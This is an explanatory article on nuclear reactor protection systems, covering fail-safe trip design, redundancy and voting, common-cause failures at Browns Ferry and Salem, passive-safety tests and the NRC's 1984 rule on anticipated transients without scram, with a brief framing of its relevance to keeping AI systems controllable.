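# Manual actuation and hardwired diverse backups in nuclear plant safety systems

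## What does a reactor protection system do, and what stands behind it?

A reactor protection system is the set of sensors, logic and circuits that automatically shuts down a nuclear reactor and starts its emergency cooling when measurements show the plant leaving safe limits. It often acts within seconds. Regulators also require that operators be able to trigger the main safety actions by hand. If the protection system is digital, regulators want those hand controls to work even when its software has failed.

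People concerned with AI look at this example because the nuclear industry has spent decades working out how to keep a dangerous machine controllable when its main computers fail. It is harder to say whether the same arrangements would work against an AI system, which could cause harm in ways that no accidental fault does.

### The chain reaction and the heat that outlasts it

A power reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms, mostly uranium. Each split, or fission, releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods absorb neutrons, so when they enter the core, too few neutrons remain to keep the reaction going. Common Westinghouse-type reactors typically have 40 to 60 control rod assemblies, according to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description*. Dropping them all into the core at once is called a reactor trip, or scram.

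A reactor keeps producing heat after a trip stops the fission, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay, which the control rods cannot stop. This decay heat is also present while the reactor runs, when it makes up less than 7 percent of the total, according to the international standard for calculating it (ISO, 2022). In the first second after a trip, it is nearly all the heat that remains, and nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) puts it at 6 to 7 percent of full power. The Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives about 2 percent within an hour and 1 percent within a day. A reactor that was making 1,000 megawatts of heat would therefore still make about 70 megawatts at first, 20 after an hour and 10 after a day, and large power reactors make roughly three times as much. The exact share depends on how long the reactor has been running and at what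 power.

If nothing carries this heat away, the water around the fuel boils off and the fuel overheats. Cooling therefore has to continue for days after a trip, which itself takes only seconds. The protection system trips the reactor and starts the engineered safety features, which cool the core and seal the containment building after an accident. These features include pumps that inject water, valves that close off pipes leading out of the containment, and sprays.

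### One disturbance, from sensor to falling rods

In a pressurized water reactor, water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water called feedwater. The resulting steam drives the turbine. If the feedwater pumps stop, the steam generators begin to dry out, and the core loses its normal means of cooling.

A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) list of loss-of-feedwater events includes one at Palo Verde 2 in Arizona in 1993. The reactor was at 85 percent power when an electrical fault stopped two of the three pumps supplying the feedwater system. The main feedwater pumps then tripped, and the reactor scrammed automatically on low water level.

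The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the safety case for a Westinghouse reactor now operating in the United States and China, gives a calculated timeline for the same kind of event. The timeline below starts when the feedwater stops.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Feedwater stops |
| 60 s | Steam generator water level falls to the trip point |
| 62 s | Control rods begin to drop |
| 70 s | Steam generator safety valves open |
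| 122 s | A passive heat exchanger begins to remove decay heat |
| 19 min | Tanks of cold borated water begin to feed the reactor |
| 4.9 h | The heat exchanger removes heat as fast as the core produces it |

The analysts chose pessimistic assumptions, including a reactor running at 102 percent of its design power, but the calculation still shows how much longer heat removal takes than shutdown. The rods start moving two seconds after the water level reaches the trip point. The coolant first cools and then warms up again, and heat removal takes almost five hours to match heat production. Other disturbances leave less time before the trip. In the same document, when the turbine stops suddenly at full power, the reactor reaches a trip point after about six seconds, or after three and a half if the plant also loses its outside power supply.

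Those two seconds are easiest to follow in an older, relay-based plant, which the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes part by part.

1. A sensor measures some quantity, such as water level or pressure, and sends a varying electrical signal to an electronic switch called a bistable.
2. The bistable compares the signal with a preset limit. While the reading is normal its output stays on. When the reading reaches the limit, the output goes to zero.
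3. That loss of voltage releases a relay in each of two separate logic cabinets, and in each cabinet a contact opens.
4. One open contact changes nothing, because current still has another path. When a second sensor channel also reaches its limit, a second contact opens and the path is broken.
5. The current had been feeding a coil that holds a large circuit breaker, the reactor trip breaker, closed. Without it the breaker opens.
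6. The breaker had been supplying the control rod drives. They lose their grip, and the rods fall into the core under their own weight.

Two trip breakers are connected in series, one for each logic cabinet, so opening either one drops all the rods. At every step, loss of current produces the safe result, a design called de-energize-to-trip.

The second job, starting the engineered safety features, uses the same sensors and logic, but the logic has to switch relays on. Each protection cabinet has about 20 master relays. A master relay switches on up to four other relays, which start pumps and move valves.

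### Redundancy, voting and the single-failure criterion

The relay example already has considerable redundancy, meaning more copies of a component than the function needs. Up to four sensor channels measure each quantity and send their signals to two sets of logic. Engineers call each separate set of safety equipment, with its own power and wiring, a division. Westinghouse documents often call the two sets of logic "trains". Newer designs may carry the separation further. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two boiling water reactors proposed in Texas, describes four divisions of sensors, trip logic and trip actuators.

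Extra channels help only if there is a sensible rule for combining them. If any one of four channels could trip the reactor, a single faulty sensor could shut down the plant unnecessarily. If all four were required, one dead sensor would block a needed trip. The usual compromise is two-out-of-four voting, in which the reactor trips when any two channels signal a trip.

Simple arithmetic shows how this helps. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and that channels fail independently. These numbers are illustrative, not plant data.

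| Voting rule | Missed trips per million emergencies | False trips per million opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One out of four | 0.01 | 39,400 |
| Two out of three | 298 | 298 |
| Two out of four | 4 | 592 |

Two-out-of-four logic gives up some protection against missed trips but causes far fewer false ones. False trips, or spurious actuations, disturb the plant and cost money. The logic also lets technicians test the equipment while the reactor runs. They set one channel to "trip", and until they finish, any one of the remaining three can shut the reactor down.

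The table holds only if the channels fail independently. If one cause can disable several channels together, multiplying their failure probabilities is no longer valid, and four channels may be little more reliable than one. This is called common-cause failure, and most of the backups described in later sections exist because of it.

The formal rule behind redundancy is the single-failure criterion, which requires that no single failure in a safety system prevent the system from doing its job. Designers assume the worst single failure they can find, without considering its probability, and show that the plant still copes. In the AP1000 feedwater analysis, cooling water reaches the passive heat exchanger's circuit if either of two parallel valves opens, so the analysts assume that one sticks closed and rely on the other.

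Westinghouse's protection system goes further than this in one case. A faulty protection instrument can itself cause the disturbance that requires a trip, for instance when the normal control system uses the same reading. The system must then tolerate a second, independent failure as well. Control equipment may also receive a protection signal through an isolating amplifier, but it cannot send signals back through the amplifier to the protection system.

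The NRC manual cites risk studies of two US plants, Surry and Sequoyah. Failure of the protection system accounted for only 6.3 percent of the estimated core-damage risk at Surry and 1.3 percent at Sequoyah, because the system is reliable. When the analysts assumed that the system never worked, the risk rose by a factor of 1,300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah. Any fault that undermined the system's reliability would therefore greatly increase the risk.

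### What the strictest rules cover

Equipment is called safety-related, and must meet the strictest nuclear quality and testing rules, because of what the plant relies on it to do. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed update to its rules, repeats the three functions that define a safety system: keeping the reactor's pressure boundary intact, shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down, and preventing or limiting accidents that could expose people off-site to radiation. The protection system is the part of the safety systems that runs from the sensors to the input terminals of the equipment that acts, so an emergency pump belongs to the safety systems but not to the protection system.

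All three functions apply "during and following design basis events". These are the disturbances and accidents that a plant must be built to withstand using its safety-related equipment, even under pessimistic assumptions. They include loss of feedwater, which the AP1000 document classes as a "fault of moderate frequency", and a complete break of a main feedwater pipe, which it puts in a much rarer category.

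Beyond-design-basis events are accidents that designers did not fully provide for because they judged them too unlikely. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains that single failures belong inside the design basis because they are likely to occur at some point in a plant's life. The NRC places common-cause failures of digital systems outside it. Analysts may therefore study these failures with realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions, and a plant may protect against them with good-quality equipment that is not safety-related. This is defensible, but it means that the backup for the protection system can be built to a lower standard than the protection system itself.

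The boundary may soon change, because in 2026 the NRC proposed adding definitions of both kinds of event to its regulations. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reported that the aim is to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", and that the agency's chairman expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The choice of design-basis events determines which equipment gets the strict treatment, so moving an event across the boundary could change what plants must install to deal with it.

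### The layers, in order

Nuclear engineers call the use of successive barriers defense in depth. Applied to controls, it gives six layers.

1. Normal control. Automatic controllers and operators keep power, pressure and water levels within the working range. Most disturbances end here.
2. Reactor trip. If normal control fails, the protection system drops the rods.
3. Engineered safety features. The protection system starts emergency cooling and seals the containment. If the rods have failed to drop, this cooling also gives operators time to stop the chain reaction by other means, such as injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons.
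4. Diverse automatic backup. Separate equipment of a different design can start some of the same actions if the protection system does not. US rules require one such system at Westinghouse plants, called AMSAC, which the NRC's *Issue 115* takes into account in estimating the risk from protection-system failures. It deals with an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), an expected disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip.
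5. Manual switches in the control room. In the older Westinghouse design there are two trip switches, and either one acts on both sets of logic.
6. Local action in the plant. Workers go to the equipment itself to open breakers, turn valves or connect portable pumps. This takes the longest. US utilities typically plan to begin installing portable equipment six to eight hours into an event, as NEI Magazine reports. That plan assumes that a pump driven by the plant's own steam starts and keeps feeding the steam generators in the meantime. If it fails at the outset and no other feedwater is available, they boil dry and the core could be uncovered.

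The layers are listed by what each one backs up, but they may act in a different order. For example, an operator who sees a problem developing can press the trip switch before the plant reaches any automatic limit.

Some analyses count the layers differently. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, Preckshot's 1994 report for the NRC, names four. It groups the ATWS equipment with normal control and places the operators' displays and manual controls in a last layer, which Preckshot called the slowest and most flexible. People can respond to events that nobody foresaw, provided they have information, time and working controls. Preckshot also pointed out that every layer, including the human one, depends on sensors, and that a single sensor failure that disabled more than one layer would leave the plant with fewer defenses than its drawings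 show.

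## Which safety actions happen by themselves when power is lost?

If a nuclear plant loses all electrical power, its control rods go into the core by themselves, but most of its emergency pumps don't run until power returns. Designers chose both arrangements, which together determine how much of the plant's safety depends on a working command system.

### Shutting down by cutting the current

In a pressurized water reactor, the control rods fall when a trip breaker cuts the current to the electromagnetic latches in their drives. That current comes from motor-generator sets (electric motors turning generators). The rods also fall if the current is cut anywhere else along its path, for example by a severed cable or a worker switching off the motor-generators.

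An undervoltage coil holds each breaker closed and releases it when the coil loses voltage. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* also shows a shunt trip coil, which normally carries no current and opens the breaker when it receives some. After worn undervoltage devices kept both breakers closed at the Salem plant in 1983, the NRC required Westinghouse plants to send the automatic trip signal to the shunt coil as well.

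Loss of power is the most likely way for a protection system to fail, according to the NRC manual, so it makes sense for that loss to cause a trip. The design does not protect against a fault that leaves the current on. NRC's *IN 85-18, Supplement 1* (1991) describes such a fault at a plant with this kind of system. The failed circuit card supplied 48 volts to both the undervoltage device and the relay controlling the shunt coil. When the automatic trip signal came, one of the two breakers stayed closed. Having two releases did not help because both depended on the same card. Operators noticed about 22 seconds later and opened the breaker with the control room switch.

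Boiling water reactors need a different mechanism because their rods enter from below and gravity would pull them out. Each rod has its own tank of water under gas pressure. Air pressure keeps the tank's valves closed, and electrically powered pilot valves hold the air in. When power is lost, the pilot valves release the air, springs open the tank valves, and the gas forces out water that drives the rods up into the core, shutting down the reactor.

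US regulations state the principle in Criterion 23 of the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. A protection system must "fail into a safe state or into a state demonstrated to be acceptable" if it loses electric power or compressed air, is disconnected, or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or radiation. The second option allows a system to do nothing when its power fails, provided the designers can justify it, and most emergency cooling relies on this.

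### Why emergency pumps wait for a command

A control rod needs no more energy once it has dropped, but a pump has to keep turning for hours or days, and no wiring can make it do that without power. The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* therefore require reliable electricity. A plant must have two physically independent circuits from the grid, one of them available within a few seconds of a loss-of-coolant accident. It must also have its own supplies, including batteries, that still do their job after any single failure.

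A valve's safe position depends on what its pipe does and on the accident. Closing a pipe that leads out of the containment keeps radioactive material in, but closing the pipe that cools an emergency pump could wreck the pump. A valve that feeds a steam generator should be open after a loss of feedwater, but closed if that generator's steam pipe has broken, because more water would boil off through the break and cool the reactor too quickly. Designers therefore choose a failure position for each valve. Springs can push some valves open or closed when air or power fails, while a valve driven by an electric motor usually stays where it was.

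A false alarm also does more harm when it starts emergency injection than when it trips the reactor. An unnecessary trip is expensive because a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity loses $1.2 million in sales if it stays off for a day, with power at $50 per megawatt-hour. The trip also creates a new need for decay heat removal, but it leaves the reactor shut down. An unnecessary start of emergency injection pushes cold water into a hot, pressurized system, and if it goes on long enough, it can overfill the system and force water out through the relief valves. These effects are a good reason to require a positive signal before the pumps start.

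A drawback of energize-to-actuate circuits is that faults can stay hidden. A broken wire may show no sign until the circuit is needed, whereas a broken wire in a de-energize-to-trip circuit puts that channel into its tripped state, which people notice. NRC's *Potential Problems in Westinghouse Molded Case Circuit Breakers* (1986) reports a case from the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where a break in a shunt trip coil's circuit could have kept a breaker from opening. The breaker protected the reactor protection system from bad voltage or frequency in its power supply.

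Technicians therefore have to test for such faults. According to the NRC manual, they pass a current through the coils of the relays that start safety equipment, large enough to show that the coils are intact but too small to operate the relays. They can run the full test, with real pumps and valves, only while the plant is shut down. Plants generally test one of the two trains this way every 18 months, alternating between them.

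### Reactors that lower their own power

Some protection needs neither a signal nor a mechanism. In most reactors, a hotter core sustains the chain reaction less well, an effect called negative temperature feedback. Hot uranium absorbs more neutrons without splitting, and in a water-cooled reactor the water expands and slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they most easily cause fission. General Design Criterion 11 requires feedback that tends to counteract a rapid power increase. Ordinary power reactors still rely on control rods to shut down, but engineers have built a few reactors that can shut down without them in certain accidents.

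The best-known demonstration took place on April 3, 1986, at the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho designed to produce 62.5 megawatts of heat. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two tests run that day from full power. In both, the reactor shut itself down without damage, with no scram and no operator action.

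For the first test, the team turned off the main pumps and let them coast to a stop over about 95 seconds. The sodium and the core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and power fell. Calculations beforehand had put the hottest fuel cladding at up to 802°C, allowing for uncertainties. The usual limit for an expected disturbance was 715°C, so the team had first heated fuel in furnaces and run one hot assembly in the reactor until it failed, to learn how long the fuel could withstand such temperatures. The sodium temperatures measured during the test agreed well with the predictions. *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* (Sumner and Wei, 2012) pairs this test with one from 1984 in which the pumps stopped similarly but the control rods went in. The earlier test showed that natural circulation, in which hot sodium rises and cooler sodium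 sinks, could carry away the decay heat.

The second test blocked the reactor's normal way of getting rid of heat. The sodium entering the core grew warmer, and by the time it had risen about 42°C, fission had essentially stopped. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. Engineers measure the strength of the push toward more or less fission, called reactivity, in cents. Because a core at full power is hot, its own heat holds the reaction back by about 30 cents compared with a core at zero power. As the power falls, that restraint disappears, and warmer incoming sodium has to replace it. Each degree Fahrenheit supplies 0.4 cents:

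30 ÷ 0.4 = 75°F, or about 42°C

*Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant* gives a measured temperature rise of about 45°C. The temperature at the top of the core fell during this test, so the reactor was moving away from its limits from the start.

These results are impressive, but they depended partly on EBR-II's equipment and fuel. The slow pump coast-down strongly affected the peak temperature, and the team had upgraded the pump controls to produce it with energy stored in spinning motor-generators. In the first test, a small auxiliary pump also ran on a battery. The team had bypassed the normal loss-of-flow trips but kept a separate automatic scram ready in case temperatures rose too far. EBR-II also used metal fuel, which conducts heat well. Planchon and colleagues expected a much less favorable response from uranium oxide, the fuel in nearly all commercial reactors.

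### Cooling a large reactor without pumps

Newer tests took place at a commercial plant, the HTR-PM at Shidao Bay in eastern China, which has two helium-cooled reactors, each designed for 250 megawatts of heat. Their fuel, coated particles inside graphite balls, can hold in its radioactive material up to about 1,620°C. According to World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation*, engineers tested the reactors on August 13 and September 1, 2023, each starting at 200 megawatts. They cut the power to the helium circulators and the feedwater pumps, then watched for 50 hours. Duckett's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* reports that the temperature rose to around 900°C, then dropped and leveled off.

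The tests showed that decay heat could leave the reactor without pumps, which is valuable, but they did not show a shutdown without control rods. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by the German safety organization GRS, points out that the loss of cooling triggered a scram and the rods went in. Some coverage went further and presented the tests as proof that the reactor cannot melt down whatever happens. GRS rejects the label "inherently safe reactor", because air or water leaking into the core could attack the graphite, and water could also increase the chain reaction.

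Conduction, radiation and natural convection can remove the HTR-PM's heat because its power density is low. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* gives it as about one-thirtieth of that in a commercial pressurized water reactor. Passive cooling at this scale also makes electricity more expensive. The plant's developers put the cost of its electricity about 20 percent above that of Chinese pressurized water reactors.

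The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) describes a test in which all the helium circulators at a 30-megawatt research reactor were stopped at full power while the control rods were deliberately kept out. Power fell almost to zero within 15 minutes. About 14 hours later the chain reaction started again, because the core had cooled and xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had decayed away. Power then settled at about 1.2 percent of full power, or 360 kilowatts, with the fuel at roughly 800°C against a design limit of 1,600°C. The reactor remained safe, but it did not stay shut down. Temperature feedback balances the heat produced against the heat removed, so keeping a cool core shut down still takes rods or some other neutron absorber.

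### What the AP1000 still needs

The AP1000 is a large water reactor with passive emergency core cooling. Gravity, gas pressure or natural circulation moves the water, so the system needs no pumps or alternating current. However, the *AP1000 Design Control Document* notes that it does need "a one-time alignment of valves". In NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, the safety-related valves that have to move fall into three groups: battery-powered valves, air-operated valves that go to their safe position when the air supply fails, and check valves, which respond to the flow.

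If everything loses power, the air-operated valves open by themselves and bring in the passive heat exchanger and the two tanks of borated water, which are enough for a loss of feedwater. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency describes the further steps that a large leak requires. As the level in the two tanks falls, battery-powered valves open in three stages to lower the reactor's pressure. Gas-pressurized tanks inject more water as the pressure falls. At a still lower tank level, explosive charges open a fourth set of valves, called squib valves, and the pressure drops far enough for water to drain in from a large tank inside the containment.

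The designers could not let all of these valves open when power fails, because opening the pressure-relief stages makes a hole in the reactor's cooling system and a squib valve cannot close after it fires. Venting therefore needs battery power and a deliberate signal, which is one reason the plant has a separate, diverse system that can also send commands. Each plant has twelve squib valves, according to Nuclear Engineering International. During one inspection, NRC staff declined to close an issue about the forces an accidental squib opening would put on the surrounding pipes.

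Another limit is that the batteries supporting the longest-running safety equipment last only 72 hours. A tank on top of the building also holds only about three days' worth of water, which wets the outside of the steel containment so that heat can escape to the air. After that, workers have to refill the tank using small pumps and run generators to keep the main instruments working.

### What people or machines must still command

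| Action | If all power and signals disappear | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the rods in a pressurized water reactor | Happens within seconds | Extra boron later, if the core is to stay off when cold |
| Running electric emergency pumps | Does not happen | Power and a start signal |
| Starting the AP1000's passive heat exchanger | Happens as valves lose air | More water after about three days |
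| Venting the AP1000 after a leak | Does not happen | Battery power and a signal |
| Removing decay heat from the HTR-PM | Happens naturally | A core free of air and water leaks |

Physical forces alone can thus trip the reactor, which is the most urgent safety action, and in some designs can cool it for several days. Operators can still shut the reactor down without relying on any computer by cutting the power to its control rods. In an older plant, though, cutting power more widely would also stop the electric pumps that cool the core.

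Passive features also handle equipment that stops much better than equipment that does the wrong thing. The EBR-II team found in its safety analysis that if a motor started pulling a control rod out during a loss-of-flow test, the added reactivity could easily overwhelm the feedback shutting the reactor down. So the team disconnected the power to the rod motors before the test began and left the scram mechanism working.

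## How can redundant safety channels all fail at once?

Identical safety channels can all fail at once if they depend on the same thing, such as a drain pipe, a maintenance routine or a flawed design. Such common-cause failures disrupted reactor shutdowns at US plants three times between 1980 and 1983 and helped persuade the NRC to require backups of a different design.

### How one shared fault changes the arithmetic

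Suppose a protection system has four channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands, and the system works as long as two of them respond. It then fails only when three or four channels fail. If the channels fail independently, the probability is

4 × 0.001³ × 0.999 + 0.001⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

or about 4 failures in a billion demands.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures come from causes that disable all four together. Engineers call this share the beta factor. The shared failures alone have a probability of

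0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

or 5 in 100,000 demands. The system now fails about 12,500 times as often as the first calculation suggested, and nearly all of that comes from the shared causes. A fifth or sixth identical channel would hardly help, because the same causes would disable it too.

Diversity, which means doing the same job by different means, can help much more. Suppose the plant adds a backup of a different design that fails once in 100 demands. Both systems then fail together with a probability of

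5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or 5 in 10 million demands. The backup is ten times less reliable than a single channel, yet it makes total failure 100 times rarer. This holds only if whatever disables the main system leaves the backup alone. If one in ten of the shared faults also disabled the backup, both would fail about 5 times in a million demands, and the improvement would shrink from a factor of 100 to about 9.

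A manual trip switch can fall well short of an ideal backup because it cannot help if the breakers or rods it depends on are jammed. The NRC's 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, cites a study of trip systems at Westinghouse plants that estimated 21 failures per million demands without operator action and 4.9 with it, only about a fourfold improvement. The study assumed that operators would trip the reactor 99 percent of the time when a trip signal was present and half the time when it was not.

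Analysts estimate beta from failure records by counting how many component failures had a cause that also affected the component's redundant counterparts. Shared failures are rare, so analysts usually have to pool records from many plants and decide case by case which failures count as shared, which makes the estimates quite uncertain.

Estimates of the failure rate of Westinghouse trip systems differ by a factor of ten. The NRC counted one failure in 4,975 demands up to 1983, or about 2 in 10,000. A later study used the failure rates of individual components between 1984 and 1995 to calculate a rate of about 2 in 100,000. The four-channel example would need a beta of 20 percent to match the first estimate and 2 percent to match the second. Because the first estimate is based on a single failure, it is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

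### How the concern arose

Regulators worried about shared failures well before plants had digital protection systems. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to systematically examine their designs for such failures. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), also known as Branch Technical Position 7-19, recounts this request.

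The AEC's 1971 general design criteria listed matters for which the agency had not yet worked out specific requirements. One was the possibility of "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in the systems that protect the reactor and control the chain reaction. License applicants still had to consider such failures.

Criterion 22 calls for diversity "to the extent practical" in the protection system. Criterion 26 requires two independent methods of controlling the chain reaction, based on different principles, one of which must use control rods. The other method only has to keep up with planned, normal power changes, so it can be much too slow to replace a scram.

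### Browns Ferry 3: a shared drain

Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama is a boiling water reactor, in which water pressure drives the control rods up into the core. Each of its 185 rods had its own drive and valves, but the drives shared a drainage system. As a rod rises, its piston pushes out about three-quarters of a gallon of water, which flows into a set of large pipes called the scram discharge volume. If these pipes are already full, pressure builds on the far side of the piston and the rod stops.

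On June 28, 1980, operators were shutting the reactor down to repair a leak in the feedwater piping. They lowered power to about a third of maximum and then scrammed the reactor by hand, which was the normal procedure. The rods on the west side of the core went in, but 76 rods on the east side stopped partway.

Indicator lights showed that the scram valves had opened for every rod, so the electrical signal had worked and the fault was probably hydraulic. The operators reset the scram, which let some water drain from the discharge pipes, and then tried to scram the reactor again. The NRC inspection report (1980) gives the sequence.

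| Scram | Time after first scram | Draining time just before | Rods still not fully in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | None | 76 |
| Second | 6 min 4 s | 94 s | 59 |
| Third | 7 min 56 s | 53 s | 47 |
| Fourth | 14 min 1 s | 160 s | 0 |

The fourth scram was automatic and began when an operator switched a water-level trip back on. The inspectors concluded that it succeeded because of the longer draining time, and that another manual scram would have worked just as well. The operators had also tried to drive the rods in individually, but a system that enforces a set order of rod movements at low power blocked them because the half-inserted rods were already out of order.

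The inspectors found no fuel damage. The east side of the core was producing less than 1 percent of its full-power heat after the first scram, and the instruments showed that the reactor as a whole had shut down.

Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, estimated that water had left only about 40 gallons of free space in the east pipes at the first scram. He based this on the draining times and the distance the rods moved on each attempt. The pipes would have had roughly 300 gallons of free space if empty.

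All six of the plant's switches for detecting water were on one small tank on the west side. The east pipes drained into it through about 150 feet of two-inch pipe that dropped less than two feet. The tank could empty faster than this pipe filled it, so the east side could fill up while the tank stayed nearly empty. Lanik found that this could happen even with every pipe clear. He also found that one blockage on the west side could cause both sets of pipes to fill, which would disable all 185 rods.

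Nobody established why the water had collected. A blocked drain or vent line seemed most likely, but when workers cut the pipes open they found nothing in them.

The investigation also found a hazard that had played no part in the event. A complete loss of air pressure opens the scram valves and drives the rods in. Lanik explained that a partial loss might open the valves just far enough to leak water into the discharge pipes without moving the rods. Within a few minutes, the pipes could be too full for a scram. In January 1981 the NRC ordered plants to add an automatic scram on low air pressure.

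Five days after the event, in *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), the NRC gave operating plants with General Electric boiling water reactors three days to check their discharge pipes for water. It also told them to train operators to deal with a partial scram, for which Browns Ferry had had no emergency procedure.

### Salem 1: two breakers and the same neglected part

Salem 1, a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor in New Jersey, had two trip breakers, and opening either one would drop the control rods. On February 25, 1983, the protection system correctly signaled a trip, but both breakers stayed closed. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, and the core was undamaged. The failure was less serious than it might have been because the reactor was at low power.

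The same thing had happened three days earlier without anyone realizing it. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), the plant's owner discovered this on February 26, when it reexamined a computer printout of the earlier event in response to NRC questions.

The automatic signal reached each breaker only through its undervoltage device, whose latch releases and pushes up a bar to open the breaker. The manual switch also sent current to the shunt trip coil, so it could open the breakers even though the undervoltage devices had stuck.

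Investigators found worn, rough latch surfaces and too little lubrication. The manufacturer expected the trip bar to need 20 to 28 ounces of force, and 31 at most. One of the six Salem breakers they tested needed 38 ounces, and friction in a worn latch could reduce the force available to push the bar.

The plant had no maintenance procedure for these breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation. At its sister reactor, Salem 2, one breaker had already failed during a test in August 1982 and one during a real trip in January 1983. Workers then cleaned and lubricated the undervoltage devices at Salem 1, but the work orders described the job as not safety-related, and the work did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. The NRC listed corrosion from this lubrication among the possible contributors to the failures of both breakers in February.

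The testing program was also poorly suited to finding the fault. Technicians exercised the breakers every week, but they used the shunt coil, which could not show whether an undervoltage device was sticking. They tested each undervoltage device only once every two months. The NRC thought wear from frequent use was the most probable cause of the failures, and that the lack of maintenance had made it worse.

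The NRC soon issued notices warning plants about problems with two breaker models besides Salem's, after trouble at McGuire and San Onofre.

### The long argument over failed trips

When Salem's breakers failed, regulators and the industry had been arguing for more than a decade about failed trips, or anticipated transients without scram (ATWS). Hanauer (1979) complained in an NRC paper, *Anticipated Transients Without Scram: Will It Ever End?*, that a resolution "continues to elude our grasp".

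The AEC published an assessment of the risk in 1973. In 1975 NRC staff reviewed each manufacturer's analysis. The NRC's *Anticipated transients without scram for light water reactors* acknowledges that the industry criticized these reviews as too conservative. Much of the dispute was about how often a trip system fails, which is hard to measure because failures are so rare. The NRC's 1978 study gave a range of 3 to 110 failures per million demands. The estimate depended partly on whether analysts used experience from naval or commercial reactors, and on which failures they counted.

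In November 1981 the NRC asked for comments on three possible rules. It received 39 responses, 31 of them from utilities, and the most common view was that no rule was needed. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983) gives the arguments for this view. Existing trip systems met approved standards and had redundancy, independence and some diversity, so they were arguably safe enough. The NRC could deal individually with plants that had reliability problems, such as Salem. New equipment would cost the industry an estimated $525 million.

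The NRC staff replied that existing systems might well cope with several independent failures but were still vulnerable to failures with a shared cause. The systems used a variety of sensors, but their logic circuits and breakers were generally identical. Each reactor needed its trip system about ten times a year, and shared failures had already occurred at Browns Ferry, Salem and the Kahl reactor in Germany. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* likewise argues that the case against fixing a problem that supposedly cannot happen is "seriously weakened when it happens".

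The two events suggested that trip systems were less reliable than the industry had argued, though neither US plant suffered core damage. Counting Browns Ferry as one failure for boiling water reactors and Salem as one for Westinghouse plants gives about 2 failures in 10,000 demands for each type, nearly twice the top of the 1978 range. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors, each with ten demands a year, would have a failed trip about every five years. These estimates are rough, but they make it hard to dismiss the problem as purely theoretical.

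### What the 1984 rule requires

The NRC published its ATWS rule, 10 CFR 50.62, on June 26, 1984. The requirements depend on who designed the reactor.

| Reactor type | Required equipment |
|---|---|
| Westinghouse pressurized water reactors | A diverse system that starts auxiliary feedwater and trips the turbine |
| Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox pressurized water reactors | The same, plus a diverse scram system |
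| General Electric boiling water reactors | Alternate rod injection, a boron injection system of a set minimum capacity, and an automatic trip of the recirculation pumps |

Much of this equipment is meant to limit the damage if the rods stay out. In a pressurized water reactor, tripping the turbine conserves the water in the steam generators, and auxiliary feedwater replaces what boils away, so the core can still get rid of heat. In a boiling water reactor, stopping the recirculation pumps cuts power from 100 percent to about 30 percent within about a minute, and boron can then finish the shutdown. The boron system must be able to inject the equivalent of 86 gallons per minute of a 13 percent sodium pentaborate solution. It must start automatically at newer plants, but the NRC decided that this would cost too much at existing plants, around $24 million each.

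Minogue's paper, which contains a late draft of the rule, explains how different the added equipment had to be. In a diverse scram system, everything after the sensors, including the component that cuts the rods' power, had to differ from the main system. Buying circuit breakers from another manufacturer would not be enough. The sensors could be of the same design, because existing systems already measured many different quantities, but the two systems could not share them. The equipment that starts feedwater and trips the turbine could use the same final devices as the main system, such as the existing breaker for a feedwater pump.

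The draft did not require the new equipment to be safety-related, redundant or qualified for earthquakes. The staff reasoned that an expected disturbance, a failed trip system and an earthquake were very unlikely to coincide. The equipment did have to keep working without grid power, and its logic needed a power supply separate from the main trip system's.

The rule would have only partly addressed the two events that preceded it. Alternate rod injection uses extra valves to release the air that holds the scram valves closed. At Browns Ferry the scram valves had already opened, so it would not have helped. The NRC separately pursued changes to the drainage system, which dealt more directly with the fault at Browns Ferry.

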